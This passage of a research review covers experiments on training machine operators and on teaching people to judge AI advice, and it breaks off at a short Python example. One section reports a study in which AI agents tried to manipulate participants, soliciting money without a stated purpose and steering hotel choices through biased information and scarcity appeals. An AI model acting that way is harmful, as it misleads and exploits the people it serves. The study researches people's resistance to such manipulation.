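The layout group had to answer every quiz question correctly before going on. Both groups then trained identically, repeating each procedure until they had done it correctly three times in a row. They took one test straight afterwards, a second in which they were asked to leave out unnecessary steps, and a third about a week later.

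| | Layout group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Average errors per procedure while learning | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Short cuts after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

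Kieras and Bovair had put needless steps into four of the procedures, which made short cuts possible. If the booster's light stays off, the guns cannot fire and the operator can report the fault at once, but everyone had been trained to set the selector and press the button first. People who knew what the light meant were much more likely to skip those steps.

The layout group learned only three of the ten procedures reliably faster than the rote group. These were the first procedure and the two in which people first had to switch from a failed accumulator to the other one. The rote group took 390 and 380 seconds to learn those two, while the layout group took 183 and 137. On the other seven procedures, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

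Most people in both groups mishandled one fault, a failure of the guns themselves. The main accumulator's light was on but pressing its button did nothing, so the fault had to lie beyond the accumulator. Trying the secondary accumulator was pointless because it fed the same guns. About 90% of the rote group tried it anyway, as did about 80% of the layout group, who had learned enough to see that it was useless. A week later, two of the 18 people who returned from the layout group handled this fault correctly, and four of the 19 from the rote group. Kieras and Bovair thought that people had merged the malfunction procedures into a single habit of trying one accumulator and then the other.

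The layout group was also more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, wrongly believing that the device could not work. This mistake made up 28% of the group's 174 errors (about 49), compared with 5% of the rote group's 300 (about 15). These people had probably misread the lights, and could have found out by pressing the button. In a factory, the equivalent would be shutting down equipment that still worked.

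Learning the layout took an average of 1,141 seconds and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. The layout group therefore trained for about 14% longer in total, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the rote group. At a saving of 76 seconds per procedure, the layout group would have needed about 15 procedures to recover the time. Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, described the time spent and the time saved as "roughly the same", which understates the difference, but he pointed out that nobody had tried to make the teaching material efficient.

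The training covered all eight malfunctions, so the tests measured how well people remembered familiar faults. A second experiment came closer to testing people on unfamiliar faults.

### Working out the steps without instructions

This time Kieras and Bovair taught no procedures. Ten people, five of whom had studied the layout, had to work out how to make the light flash and then deal with the malfunctions. They thought aloud throughout.

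All five members of the layout group began with the main accumulator, which takes at least seven actions, and they needed 7.4 on average. Four of the five in the rote group began with the secondary accumulator, which takes only five actions, and they needed 26. On the first run through the eight malfunctions, the layout group averaged 9.2 actions for each and the rote group 23.1. By its third run the rote group averaged 8.2, about the same as the layout group. Trial and error therefore worked in the end, but on a panel that nobody could damage. In a chemical works, an operator who tried 23 actions might cause damage before learning the right ones.

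In the first two runs, about half of the rote group's button presses made no sense for the device, such as those made with the power off, compared with about one in nine of the layout group's. One member of the layout group tried to fire without switching on the power, but he explained that he wanted to see whether the accumulators still held a charge.

In the recordings, people in the rote group also said that the panel seemed random, that it might work only every other time, or that the experimenters were tricking them. Four of the five mentioned confusion or frustration, and nobody in the layout group did. Kieras later suggested that much of what people call computer anxiety may come from being unable to explain or predict what a system is doing.

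Ten people is a very small sample. The layout group could also see the diagram on the wall above the panel throughout, which may explain some of the group's advantage.

### Connections and principles

The *Star Trek* text contained several kinds of information, any of which might have helped. It told a story that may have held people's interest, it gave reasons for having a booster and two accumulators, and it described which control affected which part. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these in an experiment with 30 people in four groups:

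- ten people read the story along with a description of the connections;
- ten read about the same connections without the story, with the parts renamed "buffer", "activator" and "pulser" so that the names gave no clue to what they did;
- five read the story with an account of its invented physics, involving antimatter and rings of stored energy, and saw a diagram that left out the controls;
- five read nothing about how the device worked.

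Everyone then tried to make the light flash in ten situations, eight of them with a malfunction. Both groups that knew the connections averaged 6.3 actions. The group that had read the physics averaged 17.7, and the group that had read nothing averaged 24.3. Kieras found no statistically reliable effect of the story and physics. With only five people in each of the last two groups, he could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but any benefit from the physics was small compared with the effect of knowing the connections.

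The experiment also answers an objection to the earlier results, that the advantage of knowing the connections came simply from extra study. The physics text was about as long as the other texts and came with its own quiz.

Kieras also wrote a computer program to show how little a person needs to know to operate the panel. It had a description of the diagram and about 50 general rules, and it worked roughly as follows:

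1. It looked for a path that could carry power from the source to the guns.
2. It listed the switch settings that would open the path, and applied them.
3. If the guns did not fire, it used the lights to work out which part had failed.
4. It then looked for another path that avoided that part.

The program contained no theory of electricity or phasers, only the idea that power flows along open paths. Kieras compared the program with people who knew the connections. How much reasoning the program had to do at each point accounted for a fair part of the variation in how long those people took between actions.

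Kieras and Bovair concluded from these experiments that a device model helps only if people can work out the correct steps from it. The model can be superficial and incomplete, as long as it covers the parts of the machine that matter for the person's task. Kieras added that a model is worth teaching only when working out the steps is necessary, or better than memorising them. For example, users can't work out from how a word processor works that the command for leaving it is "EUN", because a programmer chose those letters arbitrarily. Users also don't need an explanation of why the up-arrow key moves the cursor up.

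The case against teaching principles is weaker than the case for teaching connections, because the physics taught was fictional and had no bearing on the controls. Some real principles help an operator draw conclusions about particular instruments. In a closed vessel of boiling water, for instance, the temperature determines the pressure of the steam. An operator who knows this can tell that something is wrong when the temperature and pressure gauges disagree, and possibly that one of them is faulty. Such a principle would satisfy Kieras and Bovair's rule, but they did not test one.

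### Simulated plants

Experiments on process control tested the teaching of real principles, and the results were discouraging. *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) used PLANT, a computer simulation of a production process that keeps changing while the operator controls it. People had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. All four groups received minimal instructions. The first group received nothing else, the second also received guidelines for operating the plant, the third received an explanation of how the plant's variables affect one another, and the fourth received both the guidelines and the explanation.

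A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but they did not differ in how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with operating guidelines kept the plant steadier, while learning the principles had no apparent effect on performance.

This experiment directly tested the claim that Bainbridge's argument depends on, and the result was evidence against it. The result did not support training in procedures either, because people taught the guidelines were no better prepared for unfamiliar failures than people taught the principles. There could also be a small benefit that the experiment failed to detect.

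The experiment came from Morris's doctoral research. In the abstract of her dissertation, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), she writes that the fourth group also learned how the principles and guidelines were related. That should have made the principles easier to use, yet the group did no better at diagnosis. She recommended that employers put effort into good procedures, be sparing with theory, give trainees experience with a real or simulated process, and help operators use the knowledge they already have.

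Earlier research had similar results. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985), a review of research on mental models, listed five process-control studies published between 1962 and 1985 in which teaching theory or principles did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. One of the five was Rouse and Morris's own PLANT experiment. In two studies, scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not significantly predict how well people controlled a process.

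Their review found a similar pattern in other kinds of work. In a 1959 study, electronics troubleshooters knew the most theory immediately after training, when they were worst at finding faults. Three years later they knew less theory but were better at finding faults. In two experiments on mathematics, students who had learned the general ideas were better at answering questions about mathematics, while students who had learned methods of calculation were better at solving problems. Written examinations, including those that some operators take for a licence, can therefore give a misleading picture of practical ability.

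One of the five process-control studies, *Control Panel Diagnosis* (Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan, 1977), compared three methods of training people to diagnose plant failures from the instruments on a panel. Rouse and Morris counted it among the studies in which teaching theory explicitly did not help.

Members of that group went on to develop a way of teaching diagnosis that used knowledge of the plant differently. Marshall and Shepherd (1981), in *A Fault-Finding Training Programme for Continuous Plant Operators*, described a programme for trainees in chemical plants, and argued that people have no natural gift for finding faults and must learn to do it. Shepherd, in *Training Process Control Skills*, explained the method in more detail. Trainees learn five to ten rules of thumb, such as these:

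- Find where the disturbance begins. If nothing in the plant flows back to an earlier stage, symptoms spread downstream, so the fault is probably close to the symptom furthest upstream.
- Check whether the automatic controls in that area are working properly.
- If they are, and a vessel is filling up while little flows out of it, suspect a blockage in the outlet pipe.

Shepherd pointed out that the first rule is useless to someone who does not know how material flows through the plant. His trainees therefore learn the connections, as Kieras's participants did, and also a method for using them.

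Trainees practise the first rule on problems that need only that rule. Once they can solve these, they learn the second rule and solve problems that need both. The trainer hides the instrument readings and reveals each one only when a trainee asks for it. The order of the trainee's requests shows whether they are following the rules or have memorised what certain faults look like. According to Shepherd, people can diagnose faults they have never met if they follow the rules, but not if they rely on memorised patterns. He gave no figures for this, so it is better treated as an experienced researcher's judgment than as an experimental result.

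Shepherd also suggested that so many companies teach the wrong things because a trainer can easily fill a course with a diluted version of the chemistry and physics behind the plant's design, and a block of lectures is simple to schedule. He thought that separating the lectures from practice was unsatisfactory, because people develop a skill by applying what they know to practical problems.

### Complexity, relevance and practice

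Understanding the machine helped people on Kieras and Bovair's panel but made no measurable difference on Morris and Rouse's plant. The most obvious reason is that the panel was so simple. Power either reached a part or did not, and the lights changed at once. In a process plant, quantities drift and respond late, so an operator has to judge how far to open a valve and how long to wait, which a diagram of the pipes does not show. Kieras and Bovair warned that a device model could become too complex to be worth learning.

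The complexity of the equipment cannot explain everything. Kieras noted that almost all attempts to show that people use text editors better if they know how the editors work had also failed. Text editors do not drift or respond hours later. The simple panel also included a fault that nearly everybody got wrong. A proper test of this explanation would require the same teaching for a simple machine and a complex one, which none of these experiments included.

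There is better evidence that the relevance of the teaching matters, because Kieras varied it and kept the panel the same. Relevance also accounts for the results in electronics. A technician who repairs equipment by replacing faulty modules has to trace where the power or signal stops, and Ohm's law does not help her do that. It is useful when she has to find a failed component inside a module.

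This explanation is less convincing for the PLANT experiment. Morris and Rouse taught people about the system they then had to run, which is much closer to a device model than to a lecture on antimatter. Kieras could reply that these relationships were still not specific enough to lead to a diagnosis, but he could say that about any experiment that found no benefit. His rule makes a prediction only if someone decides beforehand which knowledge is specific enough, and Kieras acknowledged that this was a problem for future research. One way to decide would be to give his program a description of the system and see whether it can work out the correct steps.

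People may also fail to use what they know. In studies of puzzles and mathematics that Rouse and Morris reviewed, people who had learned a useful clue or principle generally had to be told when to apply it before it helped them. Operators can't be given such guidance for a fault that nobody foresaw. Rouse and Morris suggested training people on several different systems, some of them unfamiliar, so that they have to rely on general principles. One group of researchers found that practice in varied settings helped people solve problems in new ones, while Rouse's own work with unfamiliar settings gave less straightforward results.

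Research on monitoring also favours practice. In an experiment by Kessel and Wickens, some people learned to detect failures while controlling a system by hand, and others learned by watching. When both groups later watched an automatic system, those who had trained by hand were better at detecting failures. This supports Bainbridge's advice to keep operators in practice at manual control. However, Rouse and Morris warned that two other researchers had seemed at first to reach almost the opposite conclusion, and that the benefit of manual control may depend on how much attention it takes.

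Years of practice can make general knowledge useful. Kieras had people with extensive experience of electronics and people with none follow instructions for operating various devices. The experts were about a third faster and could operate some completely new devices without instructions. But they were sometimes overconfident. Many of them skipped the detailed instructions for a laboratory stimulator they did not recognise, plugged a lamp into the wrong socket and spent a long time trying to make it work. Kieras did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the experts may have differed in other ways too.

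The experiments give little support to teaching general theory on its own. They give better support to teaching operators how the parts of their own system connect, if the operators then use this knowledge to find faults. None of these experiments tested that combination on a complex plant against the same number of hours spent practising procedures.

### Putting the model in the display

Kieras and Bovair's layout group had a diagram in front of them while they worked out what to do. Ecological interface design takes this idea further by building the knowledge an operator needs into the control-room display. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out the theory in *Ecological Interface Design*.

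The approach grew out of safety research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Researchers there had reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators faced situations that designers had not foreseen. Control room designers usually list possible faults and provide the information needed to diagnose each one, which leaves out any faults they did not foresee.

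Vicente and Rasmussen started instead from how the plant behaves when it is working properly. Its parts and the laws of physics create fixed relationships among its measurements, and a fault breaks at least one of those relationships. An operator who can see all the relationships that matter for the plant's goals can therefore detect a fault that nobody predicted.

A water tank makes a simple example. If *V* is the volume of water, and water flows in at a rate *q*₁ and out at a rate *q*₂, then over a period *t*

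change in *V* = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *t*

Suppose 10 litres flow into a tank every minute and 7 flow out. After ten minutes the tank should hold 30 litres more. If it holds only 10 litres more, 20 litres are unaccounted for, and either the tank is leaking or a gauge is wrong. An operator whose screen shows only the valve settings and the water level sees the level rising, as expected. A screen that compared the actual rise with the expected one would reveal the problem, even if nobody had anticipated leaks.

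To decide what to show, a designer describes the plant at several levels. For process plants, Vicente and Rasmussen used five:

1. the purposes of the plant;
2. the flows of mass and energy that serve those purposes;
3. basic functions such as heating or cooling;
4. the components and how they connect;
5. the appearance and location of the components.

An operator can move up a level to learn why something is there, or down a level to see how the plant does it. Someone looking for a fault can start with the purpose the plant is failing to achieve and follow only the branches that lead to it. Kieras's diagram of connections would fit on the fourth level, and the flow of power on the second.

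The display should also let operators see a broken relationship without calculating it, for example as a distorted shape. Vicente and Rasmussen cited an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. People who judged by eye were seldom exactly right but rarely far off. Those who used arithmetic were exactly right more often, but some of their errors were enormous, so their answers varied more than ten times as much. Judging by eye may therefore be safer for an operator in a hurry, though Vicente and Rasmussen did not claim that it is always better than reasoning.

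They tested part of the approach by comparing two displays for DURESS, a computer simulation of a heating and flow process with two reservoirs. The plainer display showed the settings of the components and the variables that the operator was supposed to keep on target. The fuller one added variables from the higher levels of the description. Experts in the relevant theory and novices watched the simulation on each display. In some runs it worked normally, in others it had one fault, and in others it broke the laws of physics. After each run, the participants had to recall the final readings and say what state the system was in.

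Participants had no training in running the system or finding its faults, received no feedback on their answers, and were not told which faults to expect, so the experiment was a reasonable test of how people handle unfamiliar faults. Vicente and Rasmussen described the results as "some preliminary support" for the approach. Participants watched the process without controlling it, so the experiment could not show whether a better display leads to better action. It also could not show whether the benefit lasts once operators have used a display for years and stopped looking at most of it.

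A diagram on a screen does not always help. Gick and Holyoak gave people a drawing for a puzzle about treating a tumour with rays, and it made no difference. Beveridge and Parkins later used a drawing that highlighted the features the solution depended on, and it helped more people. Kieras had found much the same with written explanations.

Ecological interface design moves much of the work of understanding the internals to the designer. Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that a complex plant needs a complex controller, so the designer, the machine or the operator has to deal with the complexity. They also acknowledged that designers cannot display a relationship they do not know about, and that some important quantities have no sensor. Measurements are never exact, so readings will differ slightly from what the theory predicts even when nothing is wrong, and operators still have to judge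 whether a difference matters. By 1992 the approach had been little tested outside process control, although users had liked a library search system built on similar ideas.

The approach should suit a payments program fairly well, because the opening balance plus receipts minus payments must equal the closing balance, and a display could show a clerk when it doesn't. It is harder to apply to a language model that drafts the clerk's letters. The model's designers know the calculation it performs but have no comparable equation that every good letter must satisfy.

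## Experiments on teaching people how AI works before they use its advice

No equation can determine whether an AI system has drafted a good letter, so the clerk has to judge it herself. Researchers have tried to improve such judgments by showing people how an AI model works, teaching them about its mistakes, or having them practise finding those mistakes. In most of these experiments, the AI gives advice, such as a price or an answer to a question, and the person decides whether to take it. Nobody has to repair anything, so the only part of supervision these experiments test is noticing and rejecting wrong answers.

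### Measuring appropriate reliance

The usual experiment has three steps:

1. The participant judges a case alone, for example whether a hotel review is genuine.
2. The participant sees the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation.
3. The participant gives a final answer.

The experimenter picks cases with known answers, so she knows when the AI is wrong and can decide how often that happens. Participants usually don't learn during the test whether the advice was right. The difference between their first and final answers shows what the advice changed.

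Counting how often people follow the AI is not enough to show whether a lesson helped them. Suppose a clerk sorts 100 invoices into genuine and fake. Working alone, she sorts 60 correctly. The AI sorts 80 correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. They will both be right on 48 invoices and both be wrong on 8. They will disagree on the other 44, with the AI right on 32 and the clerk right on 12. The table gives invented figures for how she might handle the disagreements before any lesson, after a lesson that makes her generally suspicious of the AI, and after one that helps her tell good advice from bad.

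| | No lesson | Suspicious | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is right (32 cases) | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Accepts the AI's answer when it is wrong (12 cases) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Times she changes her answer | 22 | 11 | 22 |
| Correct final answers out of 100 | 70 | 65 | 78 |

The suspicious clerk rejects nine pieces of bad advice instead of six, but she also rejects more good advice, so her score falls. The discerning clerk changes her answer just as often as before the lesson and gets eight more invoices right. Even so, she would have scored 80 by accepting all the AI's advice. Overruling the AI raises her score only where she is more likely to be right than it is, and the AI is right in 73% of their disagreements.

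He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used two measures that keep the two kinds of mistake apart. Both cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

share of good advice accepted = good advice accepted / (good advice accepted + good advice rejected)

share of bad advice rejected = bad advice rejected / (bad advice rejected + bad advice accepted)

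The clerk starts at 50% on both measures. If she becomes more suspicious, they change to 25% and 75%. If she becomes more discerning, they rise to about 63% and 83%. A lesson has clearly improved appropriate reliance if one measure rises and the other does not fall.

Neither measure covers the eight invoices that the clerk and the AI both misjudged, although these may do the most damage because nobody queries them. The design also makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, whereas many supervisors see the AI's answer first.

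### Seeing how a simple model works

Kieras and Bovair's participants worked out what to do from a diagram of the machine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested something similar for a predictive model. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the selling prices of New York flats with the model's help. The model added up fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw these amounts with a short explanation, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features of a flat or eight. Both versions predicted the same price for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

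In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and learned the real price of each. Participants with a model then guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new flats, saw the prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The others had no model and only estimated the prices.

People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but this did not help them use it. On ordinary flats, they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Everyone with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better, on average, by accepting the model's predictions unchanged.

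The last two flats were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms but made no allowance for the missing bedrooms. People who could see how the model worked stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The researchers invented this flat, so it had no true price. The other flat was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see how the model worked estimated its price less accurately than people who could not, and people who had no model did better than people who had one.

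A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who saw its workings were no worse at correcting its large errors than those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the additional numbers had distracted people from the flat's odd layout. Guessing the model's inflated prediction might also have pulled their own estimates upwards.

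The last experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step. When a flat was odd, half the participants saw a message in red that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings stayed too close to its price, as before. With the message, they did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the prediction. Overall, people who got the message corrected the price by more than people who did not.

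People needed only ordinary knowledge of flats to notice that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom. Seeing the model's workings showed them what it would do but did not prompt them to ask whether that made sense. The researchers, however, used the workings to find mistakes. They chose the odd flats because they could see how highly the model valued bathrooms. The same information helped people who were looking for weaknesses in advance but distracted people who were pricing one flat after another. This gives some support to having specialists inspect a model and pass on warnings, though the experiments covered only one simple kind of model and people with no training in the subject.

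### Teaching people about mistakes

A lesson can also cover an AI system's mistakes without explaining how the system works. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examined how short lessons on machine learning affect people with no background in it. Such a lesson can teach that a model tends to be less accurate on cases unlike those it learned from. A model trained on Manhattan flats, for instance, may badly misprice a farmhouse. According to He and colleagues, Chiang's research found that a brief session on this point reduced over-reliance on the model in unfamiliar cases. He and colleagues summarise the research in one sentence and don't report whether people also rejected more good advice, so the lesson may have helped people recognise bad advice or only made them trust all advice less.

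Gaole He and colleagues thought people might ignore good advice because they overrated their own ability. They gave 249 people recruited online two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions. In one question, a doctor argues that his country has fewer ulcers than two others because doctors there prescribe less ulcer medicine, and the participant has to choose the fact that would most strengthen his argument. The AI was right on four questions in each set. Between the sets, everyone answered four more questions, and the AI was wrong on two of them. For half the participants, these four questions were a tutorial that gave the right answer after each one and explained why any wrong choice was wrong.

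The tutorial made no significant difference to how well people did on the second set. He and colleagues then looked separately at people who had misjudged their own scores on the first set:

- The 50 who had overrated themselves went from 46% of answers correct to 51%. They accepted more of the good advice (36%, up from 24%) and rejected more of the bad (52%, up from 29%), but none of these gains passed the strict statistical test that the researchers had set.
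- The 37 who had underrated themselves fell from 73% correct to 55%. They accepted less of the good advice (45%, down from 68%) and rejected far less of the bad (30%, down from 72%).

He and colleagues suggested that the tutorial had made the people who underrated themselves feel superior to the AI. Luck could also explain part of both changes. With only six questions, someone who guesses well is likely to count as underrating herself and to score lower next time, with or without a tutorial, while someone who guesses badly is likely to count as overrating herself and to improve. Comparing people who had the tutorial with people who did not avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no benefit from the tutorial.

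The experiment also tested explanations by highlighting, for half the participants, the passages the AI had given the most weight. The highlighting made no significant difference to their scores or to how well they used the advice, and only 28% of those who saw it rated it helpful or very helpful.

### An exercise in correcting the AI

The next idea was to let people find the AI's mistakes for themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) calls its exercise debugging, although it involved no code. Participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The AI marked the ten words that had most influenced its answer, using colour to show whether each pointed to a genuine review or a fake one. In the exercise, people corrected the colours and said whether the AI's answer was right. They were then told whether it was,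 and which words they should have recoloured. For example, the AI might have treated the word "hotel" as a sign of a fake when it should have been neutral.

The experiment had 234 participants. Everyone judged ten reviews, worked through another eight, and then judged ten more. The AI was right about eight of the reviews in each set of ten. The middle eight reviews were the debugging exercise for 177 people, and the other 57 judged them without feedback. The table gives the results for the people who did the exercise.

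| | Before the exercise | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 28% |
| Good advice accepted | 38% | 30% |
| Bad advice rejected | 64% | 61% |

They followed the AI less but did not catch more of its mistakes. They also gave fewer correct answers, and the drop was statistically significant. However, when He and colleagues compared the changes in all the groups, including the 57 people who had no exercise, they found no significant differences. The exercise clearly failed to help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

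The choice of reviews for the exercise may have contributed to the problem. To show the AI's strengths and weaknesses evenly, the researchers included four reviews that it got right and four that it got wrong, so its error rate was 50% in the exercise, compared with 20% in the test. People underestimated the AI both before and after the exercise, guessing that it had been right about roughly six reviews in ten when the true figure was eight. Practice on examples that the AI got wrong half the time was unlikely to correct that impression.

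People who never learn the right answers have to judge an AI by other signs. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin report from three randomised experiments that people's reliance on an AI depends on whether it agrees with them, particularly on cases they feel sure about. People can learn something from this agreement when their confident answers are right, but when those answers are wrong, they will lose faith in the AI if it corrects them and gain faith in it if it makes the same mistake.

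### Lessons and errors in generative AI

The models in these experiments produced a price or picked an answer from a short list. Generative AI writes text or draws pictures, so it can be wrong in many more ways. Recent studies have begun to examine how people respond to it.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, taught people how developers train a language model by having them play the part of one. The tutorial, called LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and covers three stages:

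1. The player picks the likeliest next word in a sentence.
2. The player chooses answers that imitate examples of good ones.
3. The player compares two acceptable answers and picks the one that people would rate higher.

A score on the screen, standing for the model's error or reward, moves with each choice. An AI tutor answers questions along the way.

Fan and colleagues tested the tutorial on 274 American adults in December 2025. About half took it, and the others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then rated their own AI literacy on ten questions and talked to an AI agent that was trying to influence them. Each person's agent either asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated purpose, or helped them choose a hotel while promoting some hotels as "featured".

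People who had taken the tutorial rated their AI literacy higher than people who had watched the video, at 55.2 points out of 70 compared with 51.4. They were also less likely to give in to the agent, with odds 0.58 times those of the video group. If half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to almost none. People's ratings of their own literacy did not predict whether they gave in.

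This is the best sign so far that teaching people how a language model is made can change how they behave towards one, but it gives little evidence of whether they would catch its errors. The tutorial made people less likely to give in to the charity as well as to the agent with no good reason for wanting money. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be general resistance rather than an ability to tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation. They did find hints of that ability. Among those who gave in, the tutorial group gave more to the charity on average than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the other agent ($43 against $61).

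By contrast, people who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the video group did, although it was steering them towards particular hotels. The researchers classified the agent's sentences by persuasive technique and found that 23% used information in a biased way and 15% appealed to scarcity.

The tutorial also covered persuasion, with examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, so the lesson on training may not have caused the change. Participants knew that no real money would change hands, and the agents ran on ChatGPT-4o, which is weaker than current models.

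People learn about an AI tool from seeing it fail as well as from lessons. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written requests. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules made it best for them to bid what they thought a try was worth.

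People who had seen the tool fail on one of ten diagrams bid 27 cents on average, while those who had seen three failures bid 24 cents and those who had seen five bid 21. If the diagrams were a fair guide, a tool with one failure in ten was worth up to 45 cents a try, and one with five was worth up to 25. The value therefore fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. People bid much too little for the most reliable tool and about the right amount for the least reliable. Part of the gap may reflect the effort of writing a request, or doubts about writing a clear one, rather than misjudgment.

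Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because a person would find the simple ones easy. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may accept a tool with strange weaknesses if those weaknesses are easy to learn, just as people rely on calculators, which are excellent at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they could find a mistake in a finished diagram.

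A supervisor may also look at the reasons an AI system gives. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied what people want from those reasons. The researchers used a questionnaire to find out what mattered most to each of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the option the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option, for instance by arguing that the extra money from a promotion is also a way of caring for one's children.

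When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the third adviser most often, 40% of the time. They were more cautious when an adviser would have more control. They chose none of the advisers 12% of the time when asked which one they would consult on a new task, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

The "wrong reasons" in the title are reasons the person does not share. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the results cannot show whether people recognise a false argument. They do suggest that reasons a person shares can make up for an unwelcome conclusion, which would be dangerous if those reasons were mistaken. Park and colleagues cite earlier research showing that explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, right or wrong, and that people examine its reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

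### How it works or where it fails

Lessons on where a system fails have a better record of helping people catch errors than lessons on how it works, though the evidence is thin. The favourable results came from Chiang's session on unfamiliar cases and the red message about the unusual flats. Teaching people how a model works helped them predict what a simple model would do, and LLMimic made them harder to persuade, but neither result shows that people became better at rejecting wrong answers while still accepting right ones. In three of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' four experiments, seeing the model's workings made people worse at correcting its large errors.

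The lesson has to teach people when the AI is likely to be wrong. The logic tutorial and the debugging exercise showed people that the AI could be wrong, but neither gave them a reliable way to tell when it was. Knowing only that the AI is wrong 20% of the time does not help the clerk with her invoices, because the AI is still right in most of their disagreements, so her best policy is to accept all its advice.

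Suppose instead she learns that the AI is often wrong about new suppliers. If 10 of the 44 disagreements concern new suppliers and the AI is wrong in 8 of those, she can overrule it on all 10 and accept its answer on the other 34. She then loses 2 right answers and gains 8, for a score of 86, which is higher than she or the AI could get alone.

Somebody has to discover that the AI has trouble with new suppliers, and the clerk probably won't do so by learning how a language model predicts the next word. A tester could find the problem by trying many invoices of each kind. Someone who can inspect the model might find it sooner, as the researchers did with the bathrooms. Someone would also have to recheck the warning after every update.

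The red message appeared on the screen when people needed it, much like the displays that Vicente and Rasmussen proposed for control rooms, so it was not really a lesson either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could detect unusual cases and issue such warnings. In the experiment, the researchers already knew which flats were odd, so they did not have to deal with false alarms or missed cases.

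Changing the procedure may also help. In research by Buçinca and others, people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it, ask for it, or wait for it. But people who decide first may cling to their own answers. In the hotel-review experiment, everyone decided first, and when they disagreed with the AI they switched to its answer only 31% of the time, although it was right far more often than they were.

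Knowledge of the task may matter as much as knowledge of the AI. Everyone in the hotel-review experiment received guidelines on spotting fake reviews, because earlier research had found that these guidelines greatly improved people's judgments. The experiments by He, Fan and Poursabzi-Sangdeh did not compare a lesson about AI with the same amount of time spent learning the task, so they cannot show which prepares supervisors better.

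### Fifteen minutes of teaching

These lessons were very short. The logic tutorial had four questions, the debugging exercise had eight reviews, and LLMimic took about 15 minutes. Kieras and Bovair's participants needed longer than that to learn the layout of one small panel. LLMimic could cover only a few general ideas about language models in 15 minutes, so the fact that it didn't improve people's judgment is weak evidence that a course lasting several weeks wouldn't.

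The tests also came straight after the lessons, so they cannot show how long any benefit lasts. Most participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. In the two experiments by He's group, they earned an extra 5 or 10 pence for each correct answer.

A clerk who uses the same system every day, by contrast, knows her suppliers and eventually learns of some of the AI's mistakes when an unpaid supplier calls. That feedback could teach her more about where the system fails than a short lesson would, but it comes late and leaves out the fake invoices that nobody complains about.

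## Experiments on programming skill and the checking of AI-written code

The clerk might also ask an AI system to write her a small program, and then there is code to read. Suppose she wants one that adds up a supplier's invoices and ignores duplicates, because the supplier sometimes sends the same invoice twice. The AI writes five lines of Python:

```
def total_owed(amounts):
    total = 0
    for amount in set(amounts):
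        total = total + amount
    return total
```

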